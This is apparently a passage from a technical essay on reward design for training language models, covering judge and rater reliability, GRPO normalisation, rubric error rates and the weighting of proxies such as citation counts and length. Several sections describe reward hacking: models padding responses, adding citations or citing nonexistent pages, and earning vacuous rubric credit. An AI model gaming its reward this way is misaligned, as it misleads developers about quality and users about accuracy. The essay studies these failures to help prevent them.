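Selection depends on how reliable the totals are among responses to one prompt, which usually differ less than responses across a whole dataset. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a reliability of 0.92 implies an error variance of about 0.13. If the true scores of one model's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their reliability is 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66, and selection achieves 81% of the gain it would achieve with error-free scores.

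Assuming that quality is normally distributed is a simplification, but apparently a fair one. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of responses' true quality, and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. Their formula, which makes this assumption, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. It held up under both best-of-n and another selection method, with and without label noise.

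### Dividing by a group's spread

GRPO, the training method in the medical rubric experiment, compares each response with others to the same prompt. The size and direction of the update depend on the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The division evens out the size of updates from different prompts, which makes training more stable, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains. It also removes information about whether the differences within a group were large or small.

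*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out an extreme case. If seven of eight responses get the same reward and the eighth gets a higher one, the eighth has an advantage of 2.47 and the others have −0.35. These advantages are the same whether the rewards are 0.70 and 0.71 or 0 and 1, so the update is equally large. If the judge's error is larger than 0.01, the direction of the update in the first case depends mostly on chance.

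Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on every prompt. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.20 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, the rewards have a reliability of 0.94 on the first and 0.14 on the second. Advantages on the first prompt are then nearly four times as large as on the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards makes them equally large, so the model learns as much from the mostly random rewards as from the reliable ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

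Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often noise reverses an advantage. For a response one standard deviation above or below the average of its group, the chance of the correct sign is:

Φ(√(r / (1 − r)) / √(1 − 1/G))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, G is the number of responses, and r is the reliability within the group. The paper writes r/(1 − r) as a signal-to-noise ratio. With eight responses, the sign is right 98% of the time at a reliability of 0.8, 86% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.2. Dividing by the spread doesn't change any signs, but it gives groups with many wrong signs as much influence as the others.

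A simple remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward came from a learned model whose scores were noisy and close together. It made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. A developer can also divide by the spread of the whole batch of prompts, which avoids inflating small differences.

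Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on rubric scores in *Before the Rollout Ends*. As precautions, they discarded groups in which the scores barely differed and didn't divide by the spread of scores in the remaining groups.

The spread within a group also determines which scales matter. If all eight responses are correct, correctness adds the same amount to each total and cancels out, whatever its weight. *RuACT* (2026) found that in 61% of 122,768 cases with medical rubrics, a criterion got the same verdict for every response in a group, either because all of them met it (36%) or because none did (25%). The remaining criteria decide the ranking. If the judge scores those criteria least reliably, dividing by the group's spread makes the errors as large as real differences would be.

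### Severity and shared error

The formulas so far assume that each score has its own independent error. But a severe rater lowers every score they give, so those scores share an error. If one rater scores all the responses to a prompt, the severity cancels out when the developer compares them. But if different raters score them, a response can lose because it got the stricter rater, and severity acts like random error. Having the same raters score every response to a prompt removes this problem, and averaging several raters reduces it.

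Error shared across scales is harder to remove. A rater who misses a false claim may score a response too high for correctness, helpfulness and trustworthiness alike. Adding more scales then brings in the same mistake again. With m equally weighted scales, an error variance of v on each and a correlation of c between their errors, the average has an error variance of:

v × ((1 − c)/m + c)

If c is 0, five scales reduce the error variance to 0.20v and twenty reduce it to 0.05v. If c is 0.4, five scales reduce it only to 0.52v and twenty to 0.43v, and no number of scales can bring it below 0.4v.

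HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores probably contain such shared error, since their correlation is slightly higher than independent errors would allow. Given the reliabilities above, the error these two scales add to the goodness score has a standard deviation of 0.37 if their errors are independent and 0.52 if they are perfectly correlated.

The same formula applies to averaging several judges on one scale. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, cites a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44 in the formula.

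### Yes-or-no criteria

Errors on a yes-or-no criterion can't average out to zero. If the response meets the criterion, the only possible error is a wrong no, and if it doesn't, the only possible error is a wrong yes. Averaging over many verdicts, a met criterion scores 1 − false rejection and an unmet one scores false acceptance. The difference between them is what the response gains by meeting the criterion:

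effective weight = w × (1 − false acceptance − false rejection)

Suppose the judge of the ibuprofen rubric recognises a referral to the pharmacist fairly well but struggles to decide whether an explanation is clear:

| Criterion | Points | False acceptance | False rejection | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor first | 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.8 |
| Explains the risk clearly | 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
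| Cites a source | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Is under 200 words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The rubric's author wanted a clear explanation to count for more than a citation, but on average it counts for less. A model trained on this reward has more to gain from adding a citation, even though the rubric assigns more points to a clear explanation.

If the two error rates add up to 1, the verdict carries no information and the effective weight is zero. If they add up to more than 1, the reward favours responses that fail the criterion. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for GRPO, where learning stops at a sum of 1 and reverses above it.

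Experiments show that training with a single yes-or-no reward can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves an effective weight of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, on code, wrongly accepted programs did more damage than wrongly rejected ones at the same effective weight. The formula also assumes that error rates are the same for all responses, which fails if a model learns to write the kind of response the judge wrongly accepts.

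A developer who knows the error rates can restore the intended weight by applying the earlier correction for pass rates to each verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) estimates one of these rates during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. For the explanation criterion, the correction divides by 1 − 0.35 − 0.15, or 0.5, so it doubles the noise in the verdict as well as the signal.

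### Unequal gains from equal points

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026) extends this idea to judges that give graded scores. In its experiments, the score is the judge's log-probability of "yes" minus its log-probability of "no". The paper defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate. In both cases, the effective weight is the assigned weight times the gain.

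With Mistral-7B as the judge on the PointRubric dataset, the average gain was 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3, so criteria with equal points had very unequal effects on the total.

The paper splits the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

difference in reward = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria the better response meets. The gain imbalance is positive if the better response meets the criteria with unusually large gains, and negative if the other response does. The residual is everything else, such as a score that is unusually low for a response that meets the criterion.

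Suppose response A meets two criteria with gains of 10 and 12, and response B meets only a third, with a gain of 32. The average gain is 18, so the base signal is 18/3, or 6 points in A's favour. The imbalance is (−8 − 6 − 14)/3, or about −9.3. Even with no residual, A scores about 3.3 points lower than B, although it meets twice as many criteria.

Equalising the gains is the obvious solution, but it made the rewards less accurate in two tests. The researchers used the correct labels to shift and rescale each criterion's scores, so that unmet criteria averaged 0 and met ones averaged 1. They then measured exact ranking accuracy, which is how often the rewards put a whole group of responses in the correct order by number of criteria met. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, it fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on a second dataset, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%.

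Accuracy fell because dividing by a small gain enlarges the residual. Suppose two criteria have gains of 30 and 5, and both have a residual standard deviation of 5. Rescaling changes those standard deviations to 0.17 and 1.0. The judge can hardly tell whether an output meets the second criterion, yet random variation in that criterion's score now affects the reward six times as much as random variation in the first. GRPO has much the same effect when it divides by a small group spread.

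Unequal gains can also be useful. Mistral-7B's original scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. A small gain often means the judge is uncertain, so unequal gains may roughly reduce the weight of unreliable verdicts.

### Clipping extreme scores

The paper's method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits how much any one criterion can contribute instead of equalising the gains. It pools all the scores for a prompt's responses and sorts them into a low and a high cluster. It then takes the median of each cluster, replaces any score below the lower median or above the upper one with that median, and averages the results. It needs no labels, and it finds new medians for each group of responses, so the limits follow the judge's scores as the model changes.

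Clipping raised exact ranking accuracy in all four combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points over the original scores. Of the 6,054 pairs the researchers examined in detail, clipping corrected 74 and made 35 wrong. Changing the judge helped much more. On PointRubric, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised accuracy by 9.6 points without clipping, while clipping Mistral-7B's scores raised it by 1.9.

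Clipping helped more in training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, three times with each kind of reward. Its average score on WritingBench, a writing test with its own judge, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the original scores and to 52.2 with clipping. These runs used only one model and one kind of task.

Clipping reduces extreme scores whether they are right or wrong. For example, a fully confident verdict that a response recommends a dangerous dose counts no more after clipping than a moderately confident one about formatting. The main ranking tests couldn't detect this loss because they weighted all criteria equally. In a further test that gave hard requirements three times the weight of soft ones, clipping still raised exact ranking accuracy, by 4.0 points for Mistral-7B and 0.6 for Qwen3.6-27B.

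### Error in the weights themselves

Weights that come from people's judgements also contain error. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, simulated decisions in which people's stated weights were right on average but randomly off. Weights based on judged ratios, such as "twice as important", did at least as well as weights based only on rank order, and both did substantially better than equal weights in every case. Random error in judged weights is therefore a poor reason to weight all attributes equally.

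An earlier experiment suggests that people's direct judgements can be fairly consistent. Laskey and Fischer, in *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, asked people to assess air-pollution policies by their cost and the illness and deaths that would remain. The assessments of outcomes were quite reliable and stable over two weeks.

Automated judges add another source of error if they choose new weights for each response. Zheng and colleagues studied this using group travel plans. If one traveller's satisfaction is 8 and another's is 4, the plan scores 6.0 with equal weights, but 6.4 if the judge gives the first traveller 60% of the weight. If both are at 6, the weights make no difference. The researchers reworded each plan without changing its content and had Gemini-3-Flash score every version. For groups of eight, the variance of the scores was 0.96 when the judge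 chose the weights and 0.72 when the researchers recalculated the scores with fixed, equal weights. Fixing the weights before scoring removes this error, though equal weights may be the wrong ones.

### More raters, lower weights or fewer scales

A developer with one unreliable scale can add raters to it, lower its weight or drop it. Suppose two unrelated qualities, accuracy and tone, matter equally, and both true scores have a standard deviation of one point. The accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the tone scores 0.4. The table shows the average result of choosing the best of ten responses:

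| Approach | Reliability of the total | Gain in accuracy | Gain in tone | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating error | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| Equal weights | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Half the weight on tone | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 1.69 |
| No tone scale | 0.80 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Equal weights, three raters for tone | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.86 |

Dropping the tone scale produces the most reliable total but the smallest combined gain. *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores* (Kane and Case, 2004) describes the same conflict for exams that combine two tests, such as an essay and a set of objective questions. Putting more weight on the more reliable test tends to make the total more reliable. Up to a point it also makes the total more valid, but too much weight makes it less valid. In the example, halving the weight on tone is best because it makes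 the weights proportional to the reliabilities. Dropping tone is better than weighting the two scales equally only if tone's reliability is less than a third of accuracy's.

With the lower weight, tone improves by 0.56 points instead of 0.79, although the developer cares about it as much as before. The combined gain doesn't show this loss. The loss matters less when the scales measure the same underlying quality, because rewarding the better scale then also improves what the worse one was meant to measure. Yazdani and colleagues assume this is true of rubric verdicts. In the run where their method did best, it beat a plain sum by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest medical and science criteria.

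When scores are unreliable, fitted weights can work better than weights based on importance. The gain-imbalance paper tested this on the rankings that give hard requirements triple weight. Using those official weights in the reward gave lower exact ranking accuracy than equal weights in four of ten settings, and the same accuracy in two. Weights learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten. Yao and colleagues raised their rubrics' agreement with software tests from 66.4% to 72.9% of pairs by refitting the weights. Fitted weights are adjusted to one judge's errors, so a developer should refit them after changing the judge.

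Adding raters gave the largest gain in the example, and it doesn't change what the reward is meant to measure. But more raters cost more and remove only independent error. The least reliable scale also may not be the best place to add them, since the noise a scale adds to the total is proportional to w² × s² × (1 − r). In HelpSteer2's goodness score, this value is 0.026 for coherence, 0.055 for helpfulness and 0.082 for correctness. Although coherence has by far the lowest reliability, a fourth rater for correctness would remove about three times as much noise as a fourth rater for coherence.

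## What happens when a proxy scale is weighted and optimised

A program can count the citations in a response without error, but the count is only weak evidence that the response is accurate. The weight on a proxy should reflect how strongly it indicates the objective, and people tend to set it too high. Training can also weaken the link between the proxy and the objective, so a weight that was justified before training may not be justified afterwards.

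### The correct weight for a proxy

If a developer values a proxy only as a sign of the objective, its weight should be:

weight of the proxy = weight of the objective × expected change in the objective per unit of the proxy

Suppose a developer wants accurate responses, and avoiding one false claim is worth 4 points of reward. Checking every claim takes too long, so the developer plans to count citations instead. They first check a few hundred responses by hand and find that each extra citation goes with 0.3 fewer false claims on average. A citation should therefore earn 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points.

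Skipping the hand check and giving the citation scale all the weight meant for accuracy can change which response wins. Suppose responses contain 0 to 5 false claims and 0 to 5 citations, and accuracy is worth 20 points from worst to best. Spreading those 20 points over the citation range gives each citation 4 points, more than three times the correct weight of 1.2. A response with four citations then beats a response with one citation by 7 points, even if the second earns 5 extra points for a clearer explanation. With the correct weight, the first response loses by 1.4 points.

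The figure of 0.3 fewer false claims per citation is an average. The first citation might predict 0.8 fewer false claims and the fifth none, so no single weight would suit both. The figure also depends on what else the reward includes. If the reward already includes a factuality score, the developer needs to know how many fewer false claims an extra citation predicts among responses with the same score. If that number is 0.05, a citation is worth only 0.2 points. Some readers also want citations so they can look things up, but that is a separate objective with its own weight.

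### The pollution experiment

Keeney and Raiffa argued in 1976 that judging the worth of a proxy requires complex inferences, perhaps too complex for people to make consistently. Fischer and colleagues tested this with choices about pollution control. Each participant assessed two sets of outcomes. The first described the cost of control and the amount of illness pollution caused. The second described the cost and the level of emissions, which served as a proxy for illness.

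In expected utility theory, the second set of answers should follow from the first. An emissions level can lead to various amounts of illness, so its utility is an average over them:

utility of an emissions level = sum of (probability of each illness level × utility of that illness level)

Nearly all participants gave emissions more weight than this formula allows. The bias was large, and in a simulated policy decision it caused a substantial loss of expected utility.

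The researchers compared three explanations. Under a best-guess rule, a person treats each emissions level as if it were certain to cause the most likely amount of illness. Under a worst-case rule, they assume it will cause the most illness it could. Under a relative-importance rule, they rely on a general attitude, such as "health matters more than money", without working out how much of one they would give up for the other. The data strongly favoured the relative-importance rule.

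That rule overweights proxies. Suppose the possible policies lead to anything from 0 to 1,000 cases of illness, and someone considers that range twice as important as the range of costs. Illness also depends on the weather and on where people live, so going from the lowest to the highest emissions raises expected cases only from 300 to 700. If every case counts equally, the full range of emissions is 40% as important as the full range of illness, or 0.8 times as important as the range of costs. Someone who still weights emissions twice as heavily as cost gives them two and a half times the correct weight and wrongly ranks them above cost.

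Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, call this the proxy bias and list it among the biases that are difficult to correct. They cite only the 1987 experiment as evidence, so the bias has less support than its place in a standard list might suggest. They recommend avoiding proxies, or else modelling how the proxy relates to the objective and weighting the objective. They also advise against asking people to rate importance directly, for example by dividing 100 points among the attributes.

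*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports that people adjusted their weights to an attribute's range when asked about specific improvements or trade-offs, though less than they should have. But a developer who asks how much going from no citations to five is worth still needs to estimate how many false claims those five citations are likely to prevent.

### Predicting the objectives first

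Butler, Dyer and Jia studied a way to make that estimate explicit in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (2006). They consider someone who starts with a ready-made list of attributes, as a car buyer might with a table of specifications. The person first names their objectives and judges how well the attributes predict performance on each one. They then weight the objectives, and the weights on the attributes follow:

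weight of an attribute = sum over objectives of (weight of the objective × expected change in it per unit of the attribute)

In the citation example, suppose the developer also values the reader's time at 1 point per minute, and each citation adds 0.1 minutes of reading. A citation then gets 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 points. If citations also help readers check claims, a third term would raise this figure. The developer doesn't have to decide how important citations are in general.

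Butler, Dyer and Jia simulated decision makers whose judgements contain error. The two-step method produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, except when there were few attributes and objectives. The exception makes sense because the method requires extra judgements, which add their own errors, and weighting two or three attributes directly may not be very hard. Because the decision makers were simulated, the result doesn't establish that real people would judge the links well.

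### From pollution policies to reward weights

Developers who set weights by hand could easily make the same mistake as Fischer and colleagues' participants. Labels such as "essential" and "important" express general importance, and a rubric's author can attach them to a proxy as readily as to the objective. The bicarbonate rubric, for instance, gave the formula as many points as the right dose. However, a language model wrote that rubric, so it is not evidence about people.

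A related tendency to favour quantified attributes could make the problem worse. In 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, *Does counting change what counts* (2024) found that people tended to favour options that were better on whichever attribute had numbers attached. The experiments covered decisions such as hiring, donations and public policy. Someone choosing what to reward may similarly prefer a citation count to a written description of how well a response handles its evidence. Once every scale is in the reward as a number, this preference affects only the person choosing the weights.

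The comparison with pollution also has limits. The participants had to judge the link between emissions and illness, whereas a developer can measure the link between citations and false claims on a sample. Many developers also fit weights to data instead of stating them, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2's goodness score. If the data include a good measure of the objective, fitting gives a proxy roughly the right weight for those responses, regardless of how important anyone thinks the proxy is.

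The other difference, which makes the problem worse for developers, is that the weight is part of what trains a language model and so changes its responses, whereas giving a weight to a power plant's emissions doesn't change the emissions.

### How training changes the link

The developer in the example found that each citation went with 0.3 fewer false claims, but they measured this before anyone rewarded citations. In those responses, a citation was often a sign that the model had taken the fact from a source. A model trained on the citation count can learn to add citations to claims it would have made anyway. These extra citations don't change the number of false claims, so their correct weight is 0. A citation to a page that doesn't exist is a new false claim, so its correct weight is negative. In both cases, the reward still adds 1.2 points per citation.

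A weight on a proxy such as citation count can be right for choosing among existing responses but wrong for training. Choosing only requires that responses with more citations tend to be more accurate. Training requires that what the model does to gain citations also makes its responses more accurate.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies a similar failure in rubric scores. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit, meaning a high score for a criterion when the required information or action is missing. The judge's verdict is meant to measure whether the required content is there, but it partly measures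 whether the response sounds appropriate.

Qwen3-8B was trained on HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. Three stronger models then scored responses to separate test prompts, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The training reward went up while the stronger judges' scores went down. The different prompts and stricter standard don't easily explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, though they could explain a gap between them.

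To find out what the training judges were rewarding, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the criterion but kept the generic statements. The other kept the required content and removed generic statements. The table shows how often a criterion that had earned credit still earned it after the edit:

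| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, a response with the required content was only about 11 percentage points more likely to keep its credit than one with just the generic statements. This gives a criterion worth 4 points an effective weight of about 0.4, compared with about 1.0 with GPT-5.4-mini. These estimates are probably too low for responses in general, because the test used only responses the judge had already credited, some of them wrongly. GPT-5.5 may also have left traces of the content it was supposed to remove.

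A single wrong award can reverse what the model learns from a response. Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The third reward is above the average of 0.575, so GRPO makes responses like that one more likely. If 0.1 of that reward was vacuous credit, the correct reward would be 0.5 and the average would be 0.55, so GRPO should have made such responses less likely.

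### Checks that follow the model

Fan and Yoon's remedy, MetaRubric, makes it harder for a response to earn credit without substance. The judge scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion gets the lowest of the three scores, so a response that merely sounds right should lose credit for missing content. Each training prompt also has a second version with one relevant fact changed, such as a patient's age. A response that ignores this fact will tend to lose points on one of the two versions.

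For most of the tasks, Fan and Yoon add a quiz in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the response. They keep only questions that the model can't answer without the response. The share of correct answers is close to a natural scale for whether a reader can get the facts from the response, although it covers only the facts that someone wrote questions about.

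The method also revises the rubric during training. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model often misses, and it rewrites vague criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must bring the scores closer to those of a reference panel and pass a separate check that it keeps the original requirement. For Qwen3-4B, this process revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once.

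On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Removing the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within the group, reached 13.3 without any of MetaRubric's additions. MetaRubric had the best score in most of the other comparisons, sometimes by a small margin. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

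Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B using the final version of the rubric from the start. It scored only 9.0, barely above the untrained model. They suggest that criteria adjusted to a model's mistakes late in training may give a poor signal early on. If so, a developer would need to keep revising the rubric during training, because the right wording and weights depend on what the model currently does to earn points.

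### Length as a learned proxy

A proxy can enter the reward unintentionally. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that people tend to choose the longer responses in preference datasets, so reward models can learn length as a proxy for quality. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that chatbots gained from training on human preferences. Most of the apparent gain could therefore have come from longer responses, with little change in their content.

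Rubrics can have the same effect even if no criterion mentions length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed responses to 500 prompts through eight stages of training. The average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses to the same prompt met more of the criteria that require something to be present, which carried about 90% of the weight. Length had essentially no relationship with criteria that require something to be absent.

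Each added sentence may meet another criterion, but it may also be false. If 2% of a model's claims are false, a response with 20 claims contains 0.4 false claims on average, and one with 55 claims contains 1.1. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this pattern but did not test what caused it, so the rubric may not be the only reason the responses got longer.

A developer might respond by subtracting points for length, but the direction of the bias isn't always obvious. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. The table shows how often three of them preferred the correct solution, before and after a correction for length:

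| Reward model | Correct one concise: before | After | Correct one verbose: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa did much better when the correct solution was the longer one, as expected of a model that favours length. The other two reward models did better when it was shorter. A fixed length penalty would have reduced DeBERTa's bias but worsened theirs. Fitting the correction to each model worked well for the two larger ones. It made DeBERTa's accuracy nearly equal in the two cases, but both figures were below the 50% expected from guessing.

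The form of a length penalty also affects task performance. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared subtracting a length penalty from the reward with multiplying the reward by a length factor. Subtraction lowered performance at every strength tested, while multiplication let it keep improving. One plausible reason is that subtraction still rewards a useless response for being short. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can also push training towards other features that correlate with quality. For example, a model that can no longer gain from length may use more confident wording or more headings instead.

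### A precise proxy or a noisy rating

Despite these problems, a proxy can be better than a direct rating. Suppose a developer can score accuracy by an exact count of citations, which correlates at 0.75 with true accuracy, or by one person's rating on a constructed scale. The rating is valid, meaning that the average over many raters would match true accuracy, but its reliability is only 0.43. Its correlation with true accuracy is the square root of 0.43, or about 0.66, so the count is the better measure.

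When a scale is used to select responses, the gain in accuracy is proportional to the scale's correlation with accuracy. The best of ten responses by citation count is on average 0.75 × 1.54 = 1.15 standard deviations more accurate than a typical response, compared with 1.01 for the best by a single rating. The mean of two raters' scores would do better than the count, since it has a reliability of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.78, whereas counting the citations twice adds nothing. Combining the count with one rating is better still. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.82, with about 60% of the weight on the count when both scales have the same spread.

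Training can reverse the order too, because the two scales have different kinds of error. With everything measured in standard deviations, the scores are:

citation count = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.66 × extras

rating = 0.66 × accuracy + 0.75 × luck

The extras are anything that raises the count without making the response more accurate, such as citing three sources for one obvious fact. Luck is the rater's momentary error. When a developer chooses from a fixed set of responses, both only add noise to the ranking. In training, the model can learn to produce more extras but not more luck, because the rater's error isn't a property of the response.

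To put rough numbers on this, suppose a training run has enough capacity for change to raise accuracy by one standard deviation if it changes nothing else. Suppose also that extras are ten times as cheap to change, so that the possible changes satisfy:

(change in accuracy)² + (change in extras)² / 10 = 1

The citation count rises fastest if accuracy goes up by 0.34 and extras by 2.98. This raises the count by 2.22, so a developer who relied on the old correlation would expect accuracy to have risen by 0.75 × 2.22, or 1.67. Optimising the rating instead puts all the change into accuracy, provided there are enough ratings for the luck to average out.

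| Scale | Correlation with accuracy | Gain from the best of ten | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation count | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.34 |
| One person's rating | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The last column depends heavily on how hard the extras are to change. If they were ten times as hard to change as accuracy, training on the count would raise accuracy by 0.96, and the count might be the better choice because it needs fewer samples and no raters. A large and varied set of software tests may be this kind of proxy, since the easiest way to pass it is often to write working code.

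The comparison also makes the rating look better than it would be in practice, because real raters make systematic errors as well as random ones. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors, such as favouring longer responses. If these errors are easy to exploit, training on the rating could work less well than training on a proxy that is hard to exploit, even if people designed the rating to measure the objective directly.

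A developer can check whether citations still predict fewer false claims by repeating the original measurement during training. If a new sample shows that an extra citation now goes with 0.1 fewer false claims instead of 0.3, its weight should fall from 1.2 points to 0.4. The developer can also add citations to some responses without changing their claims, since any rise in the reward then comes entirely from the proxy.
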